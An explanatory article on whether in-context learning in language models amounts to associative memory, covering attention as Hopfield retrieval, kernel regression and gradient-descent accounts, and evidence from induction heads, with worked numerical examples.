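# In-context learning as pattern completion: is it a form of associative memory?

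## What the conjecture says

A language model is a program that continues text. In-context learning is its ability to perform a task that the prompt specifies, usually through a few worked examples, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study the ability with prompts much like this one:

```
Cold pasta after an hour of waiting -> bar
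The best birthday dinner in years -> foo
Such kind staff, such good wine -> foo
The waiter was rude to my mother -> bar
Stone-cold soup and no apology ->
```

The right continuation is "bar", and a model trained only to predict text will supply it when given a dozen such lines. Each labelled line is a demonstration, and the unlabelled review at the end is the query. Training cannot have taught the model that "foo" marks a good meal, so the model has to use the prompt to work out which label goes with which kind of review.

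One conjecture is that the model works as an associative memory. On this view, the unfinished last line is a fragment, and the model fills in the rest from stored patterns that resemble it. The idea is attractive because the central operation of these models compares vectors and returns a blend of whatever matched. But it could be either of two very different claims, because "stored patterns" could mean the four lines in the prompt or something left behind by training.

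### How a transformer processes the prompt

Nearly all the models at issue are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("bar" is one token), and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. One run of these vectors through the model's layers, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. It does not change the model's weights.

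At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At the last arrow in the prompt, this vector starts out representing only an arrow, but by the final layer it has to carry the information that "bar" comes next. Attention brings in the information needed from the reviews, because the other parts of each layer work on each position separately.

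A layer contains several attention heads working side by side. (Qwen3-4B, one of the models that Gao and Gao take apart, has 36 layers of 32 heads.) Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three matrices of weights, and so gets three vectors per token: a query vector, a key and a value. To update the last arrow, the head takes the arrow's query vector and computes its dot product with the key at each position up to and including the arrow. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A function named softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the head's output is the average of the values, weighted by the shares:

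$$
\text{output}=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}
$$

Here $q$ is the query vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value at position $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key. (The word "query" does double duty in this field. The query is the unlabelled review, while a query vector belongs to one head at one position.)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that for the soup review a head attends only to the four label tokens, with scaled scores of 2 for the pasta line, 1 for the rude waiter and 0 for each of the two happy lines. The exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7, 1 and 1, so the pasta line gets 61% of the attention, the waiter 22%, and the happy lines 8% each. If the values encode the labels, "bar" gets 83% in total and "foo" 17%. Gao and Gao measure a model's preference by the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus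 that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A model whose probabilities matched those shares would have a margin of about 1.6 nats. At 2 nats the right label is roughly seven times as probable as the wrong one.

The head is meant to compare reviews, but it reads its key at the label "bar", and that token on its own contains no information about pasta. An earlier layer must already have moved some of the review's content into the residual stream at the label. The lookup therefore needs at least two attention steps, one to copy content from the review to its label and one to compare the query with the keys at the labels.

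### Memory and completion

An associative memory returns a stored item when given part of it, something that resembles it, or something that was paired with it. For example, people can recall a song from a few notes or a name from a face. This kind of retrieval doesn't require the item's address, which a program normally uses to fetch an item from a computer's memory. Pattern completion means filling in the missing part of an input using stored patterns that resemble the part given.

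In these terms, a review and its label are two halves of one pattern, and the prompt holds four complete patterns and one that lacks its label. Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, build a small memory model on this reading, with single vectors in place of whole reviews. Their procedure compares the final pair, which has zeros where the label should be, with every pair of neighbouring tokens earlier in the sequence. It then copies the missing half from the pair that matches best. The key for each pair is a weighted average of its two tokens in which the earlier one counts double, so the match depends mostly on the half that is present. Burns and colleagues add a little random noise to an item each time it appears, so the match need not be exact.

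The conjecture is that the model completes the query from patterns in the context, and that its learned weights determine what counts as similar. The soup line shares the word "cold" with the pasta line but no words with the line about the waiter. For both complaints to match the same query vector, the matrices that produce query vectors and keys must map them to similar places, and those matrices are learned in training. So even if the prompt is taken to supply every memory, training still determines which ones count as similar to the query.

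Voting lets a fixed standard of resemblance work in some cases even though the same reviews could be sorted in other ways, for instance by whether they mention restaurant staff. In the example, each label has one line that mentions staff and one that does not, so resemblance in that respect counts equally towards "foo" and "bar" and roughly cancels, while resemblance in mood favours one label. With few or lopsided demonstrations the cancellation fails, and a model that still answered well would need another way to work out which resemblance matters.

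Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, write the vote as a formula:

$$
\hat y=\sum_i w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}
$$

The $x_i$ are the demonstrated inputs, the $y_i$ are their labels, $x$ is the query, $K$ is any function that measures similarity, and $w_i$ is demonstration $i$'s share of the total weight. This method is called kernel regression, and statisticians were using it in the 1960s. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out that replacing $K$ with the exponential of a scaled dot product gives ordinary attention. A transformer could therefore do what the conjecture describes, but whether trained models use their attention heads this way remains open.

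### Lookup in the context and recall from the weights

In one version of the conjecture, best called lookup in the context, the stored patterns are the demonstrations in the prompt, so the memory lasts only as long as the prompt does. If the two "bar" lines were deleted from the example, there would be no "bar" to retrieve, even though the soup review is obviously a complaint.

In the other version, recall from the weights, the model learned the patterns in training and the context cues it to recall them. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) develop a modern form of this version in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*. In their model, each stored memory's score has two main parts, a bias that depends on the context and a term for how closely the memory resembles the query. If a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and Egypt with Cairo, then gives France, the demonstrations raise the scores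 of all capital cities and the query singles out Paris, which need not appear in the prompt.

Recall alone is not enough to answer the foo/bar prompt. The model learned in training that people complain about cold soup, so the prompt may well lead it to recall "complaint". But nothing in the weights links "complaint" to "bar", so that link has to come from the demonstrations. Both versions could therefore be true of a single answer, if the model recalls "complaint" from its weights and then looks up "bar" in the demonstrations.

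If the labels are "positive" and "negative" instead of "foo" and "bar", the model could do the task by recall alone, using the demonstrations only to tell what sort of answer fits. Nonsense labels matter because an experiment with ordinary sentiment labels can show excellent in-context learning but provide very little evidence about which version of the conjecture is right.

### Who proposed it

*In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (Zhao, 2023) is the clearest early statement of the conjecture in terms of associative memory. It dates from November 2023, after Zhao presented a version at a machine-learning workshop that summer. The paper builds on the Hopfield network, the best-known artificial associative memory, without separating two versions of the conjecture, recall from the pretrained weights and lookup in the context. Its prose describes the whole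 prompt as a cue that the model uses to reconstruct the answer from information stored during pretraining. Its equations, however, match the query vector against patterns computed from the context's own tokens, and the pretrained weights enter only as the matrices that transform those tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues put the idea forward before Zhao. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), they proposed that most in-context learning in large models is a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of pattern completion. They started from the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records in each token's residual stream which token came before it.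 In the fuzzy version, the earlier item only has to resemble A, as the pasta line resembles the soup line. The proposal explicitly describes lookup in the context, though Olsson and colleagues do not present it as a theory of associative memory. They also use "in-context learning" more broadly, to mean that models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, so evidence about in-context learning in this sense may not apply to labelled reviews.

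By December 2022, the memory interpretation was familiar enough that *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) listed it among the leading explanations of in-context learning before offering a rival. The underlying calculation predates the transformer. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) classified a new image by a similarity-weighted sum of the labels of a few examples, and noted that this could be understood as an associative memory that points to the matching example and retrieves its label. However, they had designed and trained their network to work that way. The claim that a language model arrives at something similar merely by learning to predict text is bolder, and Olsson and colleagues deserve more credit for it than Zhao.

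### Two rival views

Task inference is the view that the model uses the demonstrations to infer which known task is under way. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a model trained on coherent documents must learn to infer the hidden concept behind each one. On their account, it treats a prompt the same way, averaging its predictions over the possible concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. For the reviews, the model would infer the rule "label by mood, with bar for bad" and apply it to the soup without needing to consult the pasta line again.

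The learning algorithm view is that the forward pass fits a function to the demonstrations. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* proposes that the layers perform steps of gradient descent on a small implicit model held in the activations. Gradient descent is the procedure that ordinarily trains a network by adjusting its weights slightly to reduce its error. For the reviews, the layers would fit a small classifier to the four labelled lines and then run it on the fifth.

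### What each view predicts

These views partly overlap. For example, Han and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the predictions of task inference converge to a similarity-weighted vote as the number of demonstrations grows. But in their simplest forms, the views imply different results when someone changes the prompt or the model.

Reordering the demonstrations is a poor way to distinguish these accounts, because an effect of order in a real model would be a problem for nearly all of them. A sum of weighted votes is the same in any order, and Han and colleagues state that kernel regression should ignore order. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain that the same is true of task inference. If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, their joint probability is a product, which does not depend on the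 order of its factors. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, make the same point about gradient descent, which averages the error over all the examples before taking a step. Order would matter if gradient descent updated on one example at a time.

Asking for an answer that appears in none of the demonstrations separates the views much better. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that states the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The model can't copy the answer, "Polish", because it isn't in the prompt. Swapping the labels is also informative, but the prediction depends on which words are used, because "positive" and "negative" have usual meanings that can interfere with the swap, while "foo" and "bar" do not.

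The last row of the table is about removing the attention heads that match and copy. The rival accounts may be compatible with more than one result here, because the same heads might carry evidence about the task or take part in the fitting.

| Change | Lookup in the context | Recall from the weights | Task inference | Learning algorithm view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Add demonstrations similar to the query | Clear gain, if their labels are right | Gain only if they sharpen the cue | Gain only until the task is clear | Gain if the fit was loose near the query |
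| (b) Reorder the demonstrations | No effect | Little effect, if the cue stays the same | No effect | No effect, unless updates go one example at a time |
| (c) Exchange the labels | Answer flips | Answer stays with the usual meaning of the words; no prediction for "foo" and "bar" | Answer flips for "foo" and "bar"; resists if the exchanged task was rare in training | Answer flips, given enough fitting |
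| (d) Ask for an output that no demonstration contains | Failure | Success, if training stored the answer | Success, if the task is a known one | Success, if the fitted function can produce it, as with numbers |
| (e) Remove the heads that match and copy | Collapse, above all with nonsense labels | Little harm, unless they carry the cue | Little harm, unless they carry the evidence about the task | Little harm, unless they do the fitting |

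## Theory: attention as one step of memory retrieval

The best theoretical argument for the conjecture is that, under certain restrictions, the softmax attention formula is identical to one step of retrieval in a modern variant of the Hopfield network. The derivation starts from Hopfield's 1982 model and changes little except the function that scores a match.

### Hopfield's network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, set out to describe a memory that returns a whole item when given any large enough part of it. His example is a physics reference from 1941 by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve it, and an ideal memory would also cope with the misspelling "Vannier". (Hopfield was unknowingly building on work that Amari had published in 1972, as *Memorization and Generalization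 in Generative Models* (2026) points out.)

The network has $N$ neurons, each of which is either +1 or −1. Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but the later papers use ±1, which makes the algebra tidier. A pattern is a list of $N$ such values. To store $P$ patterns $m_1,\dots,m_P$, set the connection between neurons $j$ and $k$ to

$$
T_{jk}=\sum_{i=1}^{P} m_{ij}\,m_{ik}\qquad (j\neq k)
$$

so that two neurons which agree in most of the stored patterns get a positive connection. To recall a pattern, start the network at the cue $x$, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. Then visit the neurons one at a time and set each to the sign of its input from the others, $h_j=\sum_k T_{jk}x_k$.

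This procedure has to stop somewhere, because every change lowers a quantity that Hopfield called the energy:

$$
E(x)=-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq k}T_{jk}\,x_j x_k=-\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{P}(m_i\cdot x)^2+\text{constant}
$$

Changing neuron $j$ changes the energy by $-h_j$ times the change in $x_j$. The rule only moves $x_j$ towards the sign of $h_j$, so the energy cannot rise. If there are few enough patterns, each lies at the bottom of its own valley, and a cue that starts on the slope runs down to the pattern. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 neurons and five patterns, a cue with up to five wrong entries led to the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. With twelve wrong entries, the figure was about 20%.

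But the valleys interfere with each other. Suppose the network is in one of the stored patterns. That pattern contributes about $N$ to each $h_j$, in the right direction. Every other pattern contributes a random amount of about $\sqrt N$, and together they produce noise of about $\sqrt{PN}$. The signal exceeds the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N/P}$, so the number of patterns can only grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Hopfield found that recall broke down at about $0.15N$ patterns. With 100 neurons, five patterns were almost always stable, but with fifteen, about half of them drifted to quite different states.

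### Sharper energies

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, trace the problem to the square in the energy. Squaring makes a good match count for more than a poor one, but not by enough, so many poor matches can add up to as much as the good one. They replace the square with a general function $F$:

$$
E(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{P}F(m_i\cdot x)
$$

Taking $F(z)=z^2$ gives back the old network, apart from a constant factor, while $z^3$ or $z^4$ gives narrower and deeper valleys.

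A network of three neurons is enough to show the difference. Krotov and Hopfield store the four lines of the truth table for "exclusive or" as the patterns (−1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), where the last entry is the output. The network receives two inputs and has to fill in the output, which is close to a small version of the foo/bar prompt. With squares, the energy is −12 for all eight possible states, so it doesn't favor either output. With cubes, it is −24 at the four stored patterns and +24 everywhere else, so the right output always has the lower energy.

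With $F(z)=z^n$, the number of random patterns the network can hold grows as $N^{n-1}$. Krotov and Hopfield count a pattern as stored if each neuron has less than a 0.5% chance of being unstable. By their formulas, a network of 100 neurons can hold about 14 patterns with $n=2$ and about 500 with $n=3$.

They also used the network to classify handwritten digits, by treating an image and its label as a single pattern. The network had 784 neurons for the pixels and ten for the labels. With the pixels held fixed, one update of the label neurons completed the pattern, and with cubes the error on test images was below 1.6%. However, the 2,000 stored patterns were vectors that the network had learned by gradient descent, not images from the training set, so in the terms of the conjecture this was recall from the weights. At low powers, the learned vectors looked like features that many digits share,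 and several contributed to each answer, while at high powers they looked like whole digits, and a single one could determine the answer.

Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, let $F(z)=e^z$. They proved that the number of random patterns the network can store then grows exponentially with $N$, up to nearly $2^{N/2}$, and that the network can still repair a cue in which a fixed fraction of the entries are wrong. The more errors it has to repair, the fewer patterns it can hold. The theorem concerns very large networks, but putting $N=100$ into its formula roughly illustrates this tradeoff. The limit is about $10^{15}$ patterns if the cue is perfect, about $10^8$ if a tenth of its entries are wrong, and about 700 if a quarter are.

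These enormous capacities matter little for in-context learning, though they get a lot of attention in the literature. A dozen demonstrations fit easily in any of these memories. How well the memory retrieves the right pattern from a poor cue matters much more, because the query is a new review that only resembles the old ones.

### From the energy to attention

The vectors in a transformer are not made of ±1s, so the last step is to let the entries be any real numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, do so by taking the logarithm of the exponential sum and adding a term for the length of $x$:

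$$
E(x)=-\frac1b\log\sum_i \exp(b\,m_i\cdot x)+\frac12\,x\cdot x
$$

This leaves out two constants, which do not affect retrieval. The number $b$ sets how sharply the energy differs between good and poor matches. The length term keeps the energy from falling without limit as $x$ gets longer, which could not happen when every entry was ±1 because the length of $x$ was fixed.

To go downhill, differentiate. The derivative of the logarithm is a ratio of exponentials, which is exactly what softmax computes:

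$$
\nabla E(x)=x-\sum_i p_i\,m_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(b\,m_i\cdot x)}{\sum_j\exp(b\,m_j\cdot x)}
$$

Now take one step of gradient descent with a step size of one. The old $x$ cancels:

$$
x_{\text{new}}=x-\nabla E(x)=\sum_i p_i\,m_i
$$

This is the attention formula, with $x$ as the query vector, the stored patterns as both keys and values, and $b=1/\sqrt d$. Zhao's version of the conjecture depends on this identity.

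A full step of gradient descent cannot raise the energy here, although in general it can overshoot the minimum. The logarithmic part of the energy, with its minus sign, curves downwards everywhere, so it never rises above its tangent at $x$. Replacing this part with its tangent gives a simple bowl that touches the true energy at $x$ and is nowhere below it. The full step moves to the bottom of the bowl, at $\sum_i p_i m_i$, so it cannot raise the true energy. Ramsauer and colleagues derived the update this way. *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Sengupta and Bietti, 2025) explicitly describes it as a gradient step.

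### A worked example

This example uses three patterns in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the input (0.8, 0.6). To connect it with the reviews, we label the first pattern "bar" and the other two "foo".

| Pattern | Label | Dot product with input | Weight at $b=1$ | Weight at $b=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | bar | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| (0, 1) | foo | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| (−1, 0) | foo | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

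At $b=8$ the output is (0.83, 0.17), which is mostly the pattern (1, 0) with some of the other patterns mixed in. A second step gives (0.995, 0.005), so the network is recalling a single memory. At $b=1$ the output is (0.39, 0.41), which isn't close to any of the patterns. Further steps lead to roughly (0, 0.44) from any starting point, because the energy has only one valley at this value of $b$. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish this kind of overall average from recall of a single pattern, and describe an intermediate case in which the network settles on the average of a few similar patterns.

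One way to include the labels is to make each one part of its pattern, as Krotov and Hopfield did with the digits. With "bar" as +1 and "foo" as −1, the patterns become (1, 0, +1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, −1), and the input, whose label is blank, becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0). Because of the zero, the labels do not affect the dot products, and the weights are the same as before. One step then fills the blank with the weighted average of the labels, which is 0.66 at $b=8$. The other way is to keep the patterns as keys and use the labels as separate values, as attention does, which also gives 0.66. So for a single step, completing a pattern and recalling a paired item are the same calculation. They differ only if the network takes a second step, because the guessed label then affects the dot products.

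At $b=1$ the average of the labels is −0.01, which very slightly favors "foo". The bar pattern is the best match, but the two foo patterns together outweigh it. The value of $b$ therefore determines whether the network returns the label of the nearest memory or an average over all of them, and the two can disagree. In a trained transformer $b$ is nominally fixed at $1/\sqrt d$, but longer query and key vectors have the same effect as a larger $b$, so training can put a head anywhere between these two behaviors.

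Hopfield would have regarded the blend as a failure. He contrasted his network with earlier linear memories, which respond to a mixture of two cues with the same mixture of the two paired outputs, and he wanted a memory that retrieves just one of them. The blend is more useful for a language model, since the model's final output is a set of probabilities.

Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one step is typically enough for retrieval, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the stored pattern becomes better separated from the rest. The separation of a pattern is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The bound on the error also grows with the distance between the cue and the pattern, and for patterns of length one it is useful only if that distance is less than half the separation. In the example, the separation of (1, 0) is 1 and the distance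 is 0.63, so the bound does not rule out any error that could occur. The theorem therefore does not fully support the conjecture, because its guarantee covers a damaged copy of a stored item, while a prompt usually ends with a different item of the same kind.

Their capacity theorem guarantees a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension, but in the paper's two worked examples, the formula gives only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and about 11 in 75. These are lower limits, and a real network may well hold far more.

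Ramsauer and colleagues also used the theory to classify the heads of trained transformers. Heads in the early layers mostly averaged over everything, and those in higher layers mostly averaged over a subset. These heads are most naturally described as pooling, and only a generous reading would call this the recall of a particular memory. Still, the conjecture requires averaging over a subset if several complaints in the prompt are to contribute to predicting "bar".

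### The same calculation under other names

The identity is correct, and the worked example really is memory retrieval. Unfortunately, it is also two other things.

One of them is the kernel regression of the 1960s. When all the stored patterns have length one, as they do here, the squared distance between a pattern and the input is $1+x\cdot x-2\,m_i\cdot x$. Everything in this expression except the dot product is the same for every pattern, so it cancels in the softmax, and

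$$
p_i=\frac{\exp(-\tfrac b2\lVert x-m_i\rVert^2)}{\sum_j\exp(-\tfrac b2\lVert x-m_j\rVert^2)}
$$

In statistical terms, this is an average with a Gaussian kernel of width $1/\sqrt b$. Raising $b$ from 1 to 8, which turned blending into recall, narrowed the kernel's width from 1 to 0.35. *Nonparametric Modern Hopfield Models*, by Hu, Chen and colleagues, uses this statistical view from the start, treating storage and retrieval as a regression problem.

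The other coincidence is more awkward, because it involves one of the rival views. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* works with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the dot products themselves as weights. Suppose that a learner wants a matrix $W$ that maps each demonstrated input $x_i$ to its label $y_i$. It starts from $W=0$ and takes one gradient step of size $r$ on the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$. The result is

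$$
W=r\sum_i y_i\,x_i^{\top},\qquad Wx=r\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)
$$

The prediction on the right is linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the labels as values. (*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* averages the error over the $N$ demonstrations, which only divides the step by $N$.) The matrix on the left is also the classical outer-product memory, which adds up one product for each stored pair. Hopfield's connections are set the same way, with each pattern paired with itself. So when a layer computes this sum, no fact about the layer makes it a learner rather than a memory, or the reverse.

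Von Oswald and colleagues nevertheless present gradient descent as a mechanism that differs significantly from associative memory, and cite Ramsauer and colleagues as the contrast. They are right about the general case, but the difference appears only after the first step. In the example, with $r=0.5$, the first step gives $W=(1,-0.5)$ and a score of 0.5 for the input, which favours "bar". The pattern (0, 1) now has a score of −0.5, but its label is −1, so the second step of gradient descent changes $W$ to (1, −0.75). This lowers the input's score to 0.35. With further steps, the score approaches 0.2 as $W$ approaches $(1,-1)$, which fits all three labels exactly. An outer-product memory never makes this correction, because it adds up the pairs regardless of whether it can already reproduce them.

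A Hopfield network can also take several steps, each of which moves the cue towards the stored patterns without changing the patterns. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, each layer instead subtracts from every label the part that the fit already explains, and the next layer works on what remains. In principle, researchers could tell the two mechanisms apart in a trained model with several layers by checking whether the representation of the query changes or the representations of the labels do.

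Repeating a demonstration is another way to distinguish the two accounts. If the prompt contained (0, 1) with the label "foo" twice, softmax attention would count it twice, and at $b=8$ the share for "bar" would fall from 0.83 to 0.71. The exact fit $W=(1,-1)$ would not change, since it already gets that demonstration right. But a single step of gradient descent would also count the duplicate twice. The two accounts differ only after more steps, so this test cannot distinguish them in a single attention layer, which takes only one step.

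### What the identity leaves out

The equivalence between attention and one step of memory retrieval applies to a single attention head whose query, key and value matrices leave their inputs unchanged, a restriction that both *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) and *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) state. Trained transformers have none of these properties, and some of the differences matter more than others.

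The learned matrices matter most. A Hopfield network uses a fixed measure of resemblance, usually the dot product, as *Adaptive Hopfield Network* (2025) observes, whereas a transformer learns its measure. Ramsauer and colleagues allow for this by first mapping the stored items and the cue into a common space, and then multiplying the result by one more matrix to produce the values. The formula still holds with these additions, but much of the interesting computation now happens in the maps rather than in the memory, because the maps have to place cold soup and a rude waiter close together before retrieval can begin.

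In the pure Hopfield network, the output is the same kind of thing as the input, so the network can feed it back in and descend further. When a head has separate values, such as one that compares reviews and returns labels, its output isn't a sensible next query vector. The picture of a state rolling down into a valley then describes, at best, how the head matches reviews, not how it produces the label.

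Transformers also add each head's output to the residual stream, while the Hopfield update replaces the old state, because the old $x$ cancels in the derivation above. Other heads and the rest of the layer add to the stream too, and the next layer uses different matrices, which amounts to a different energy function. A stack of such layers is therefore not guaranteed to decrease any single energy function.

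Stopping after one step may not be a serious departure. In the example, one step at $b=8$ gives the right label, and the second step mainly removes the contamination. Smart and colleagues find tasks on which one step does better than running the memory to convergence, because full retrieval loses details of the query.

None of this refutes the conjecture, but it means the identity describes only what one part of a transformer can compute. It would be true even if no language model had ever used an attention head to look up a demonstration.

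### Demonstrations as changes to the landscape

Wu, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) apply the identity to in-context learning in *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval*. For models with a single attention layer, they treat the demonstrations as memories on which retrieval depends. Adding a demonstration reshapes the energy landscape, which changes where the query ends up.

To see what reshaping means, suppose the prompt in the worked example gains a fourth demonstration, (0.6, 0.8), with the label "foo". Its dot product with the input is 0.96, higher than any of the others. At $b=8$ it gets 75% of the attention weight and (1, 0) gets 21%, so the answer changes from "bar" to "foo". The model's parameters and the query are unchanged, but the new pattern has made a deeper valley next to the input.

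Wu and colleagues then connect this picture with task inference. They build on a result from *What and How Does In-Context Learning Learn*, in which Zhang et al. study the averaging over possible tasks that Xie and colleagues describe, calling it Bayesian model averaging. Zhang et al. prove that attention performs this averaging if the prompt contains enough examples and the data follow a Gaussian linear model, in which labels depend linearly on features of the inputs, with normally distributed noise. Wu and colleagues work out how the demonstrations shape the prediction in Gaussian linear regression. They also recover a known bound on how well one-layer attention generalises, which relies on stability, meaning that the output can't change much when one example does.

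Wu and colleagues call their case exactly solvable, which is a merit in a field with many loose analogies, but it is solvable largely because the rival accounts differ little in this case. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, averaging over every possible linear task gives the same prediction as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. That prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated labels, so it resembles memory retrieval, but it is also a fitted function of the sort that gradient descent can find. A proof that in-context learning is memory retrieval in this setting is therefore compatible with its also being task inference and a learning algorithm. Recovering the earlier bound shows that the new description is consistent with the old one, but doesn't favour either.

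The experiments have a similar limitation. The plain-language summary of *In-Context Learning as Conditioned Associative Memory Retrieval* reports that, in a simplified language model, in-context learning was stronger when the examples resembled the test case, were accurate and came from a familiar setting. Lookup in the context predicts the benefits of resemblance and accuracy, but any reasonable learning method would also benefit from relevant, correct data. The benefit of a familiar setting is, if anything, what task inference predicts most directly. Memory can also explain it if training teaches the model which inputs to treat as similar, but that assumption isn't part of the identity.

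### If everything is an associative memory

A more radical worry is that the term "associative memory" may be broad enough to cover every sequence model, which would make the conjecture true but uninformative.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) come close to showing this in *Nested Learning*, though they present it as a strength of their theory. They describe a neural network and its training as a set of nested optimisation problems, each of which compresses its own stream of data. On this account, attention is an associative memory, and so are modern recurrent networks, which update a state of fixed size as they read a text. The training procedure is also an associative memory, because it teaches the network to map each layer's inputs to the errors at that layer. They also treat Adam, the standard variant of gradient descent for training language models, as a memory for gradients.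 They conclude that pretraining is itself a form of in-context learning, with all the training data as the context.

Treating gradient descent as an associative memory may be very fruitful for designing new architectures, but it creates a problem for the conjecture. The learning algorithm view would become a special case of the conjecture instead of a rival to it, so no experiment could support one over the other.

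The conjecture does not depend on the label "associative memory." It is that the answer comes from the separate items in the prompt that best match the query. A recurrent network that has compressed the whole prompt into a general rule for sorting reviews may well be an associative memory in the broad sense, but it does not work this way, and the Adam optimizer certainly doesn't.

*Nested Learning* draws much the same distinctions when it discusses particular models. Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model to a patient who can't form new long-term memories and has only the immediate present and the distant past. For the model, the present is whatever fits in the context, and the past is what training stored in the weights. They also distinguish attention, which they call a non-parametric solution to a regression problem on the tokens, from recurrent models that fit parameters as they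 process the tokens and keep only the result. Attention keeps the examples themselves and uses them afresh for each query.

So the conjecture still has content under the broad definition, but one common argument for it fails. Showing that a model's equations have the form of an associative memory is not enough to show that the model is recalling something. The equations for the three patterns above had that form both at $b=8$, where the answer came from the nearest memory, and at $b=1$, where the other memories together outweighed the nearest one. Finding out which of these a trained model does, if either, requires examining its learned weights or changing the examples and seeing what happens to the answer.

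## Small models trained to copy and recall

Learned weights are easiest to interpret in models with very few layers, trained on tasks that require little besides copying from the context. Several groups have trained such models and have repeatedly found the same circuit, the induction head.

### How an induction head works

If each word is one token and the text repeats itself, the token after "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" is "Dursley". To predict it by lookup, a head at the second "Mrs" has to attend to "Dursley". But in the first layer, the key at "Dursley" depends only on that word and its position, so it doesn't encode that "Mrs" came just before.

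An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it and stores that previous token's identity at the later token's position. The induction head then compares the current token with these stored identities.

| Token | Mark left by the earlier head | Does the mark match the current token, "Mrs"? |
|---|---|---|
| Mrs | none | no |
| Dursley | "Mrs" came before | yes |
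| met | "Dursley" came before | no |
| Mrs | "met" came before | no |

The head therefore attends to "Dursley" and copies the value there, which raises the probability of "Dursley". The key contains what came before the token, and the value contains the token itself.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. During the repeat, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's probability. Since the sequence is random, the model can't have learned these pairs in training, so a head that meets both criteria is retrieving the next token from the context. A one-layer model can't form this circuit because the induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each position.

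### The evidence from training

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and tracked how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference stayed below 0.15 nats until a model had read about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4 nats, which makes the right token about one and a half times as probable, and it barely changed afterward. Induction heads formed in the same window. Predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as one would expect from copying. They improved for later appearances of "the Dursleys" and got worse for the first "Mrs Potter", which follows two instances of "Mrs Dursley".

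This part of the evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that other kinds of heads that work in pairs could form at the same time, and large models have room for many of them.

A change to the architecture gives better evidence. Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$
k_j^{\text{new}}=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}
$$

Training sets a separate value of $s$, between 0 and 1, for each head. The mixture performs the earlier head's function, so even a one-layer model can match on the preceding token. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than they did without it. So the ability to match on the preceding token is enough to produce the jump, at least in small models.

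The most direct test is to remove heads from a trained model. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. In small models that also had the usual feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, removing them clearly reduced it, but Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. They removed no heads from their full-scale models, where they rely on the correlation and on a few heads that copy random strings but also make looser matches. One of these heads put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one, even though the words differed.

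After the jump, a two-layer model also scores about the same as the 13-billion-parameter model, but it is hard to believe that both would do equally well on the foo/bar reviews. The causal evidence is therefore good for small models and for predicting ordinary text, but much weaker for tasks defined by demonstrations.

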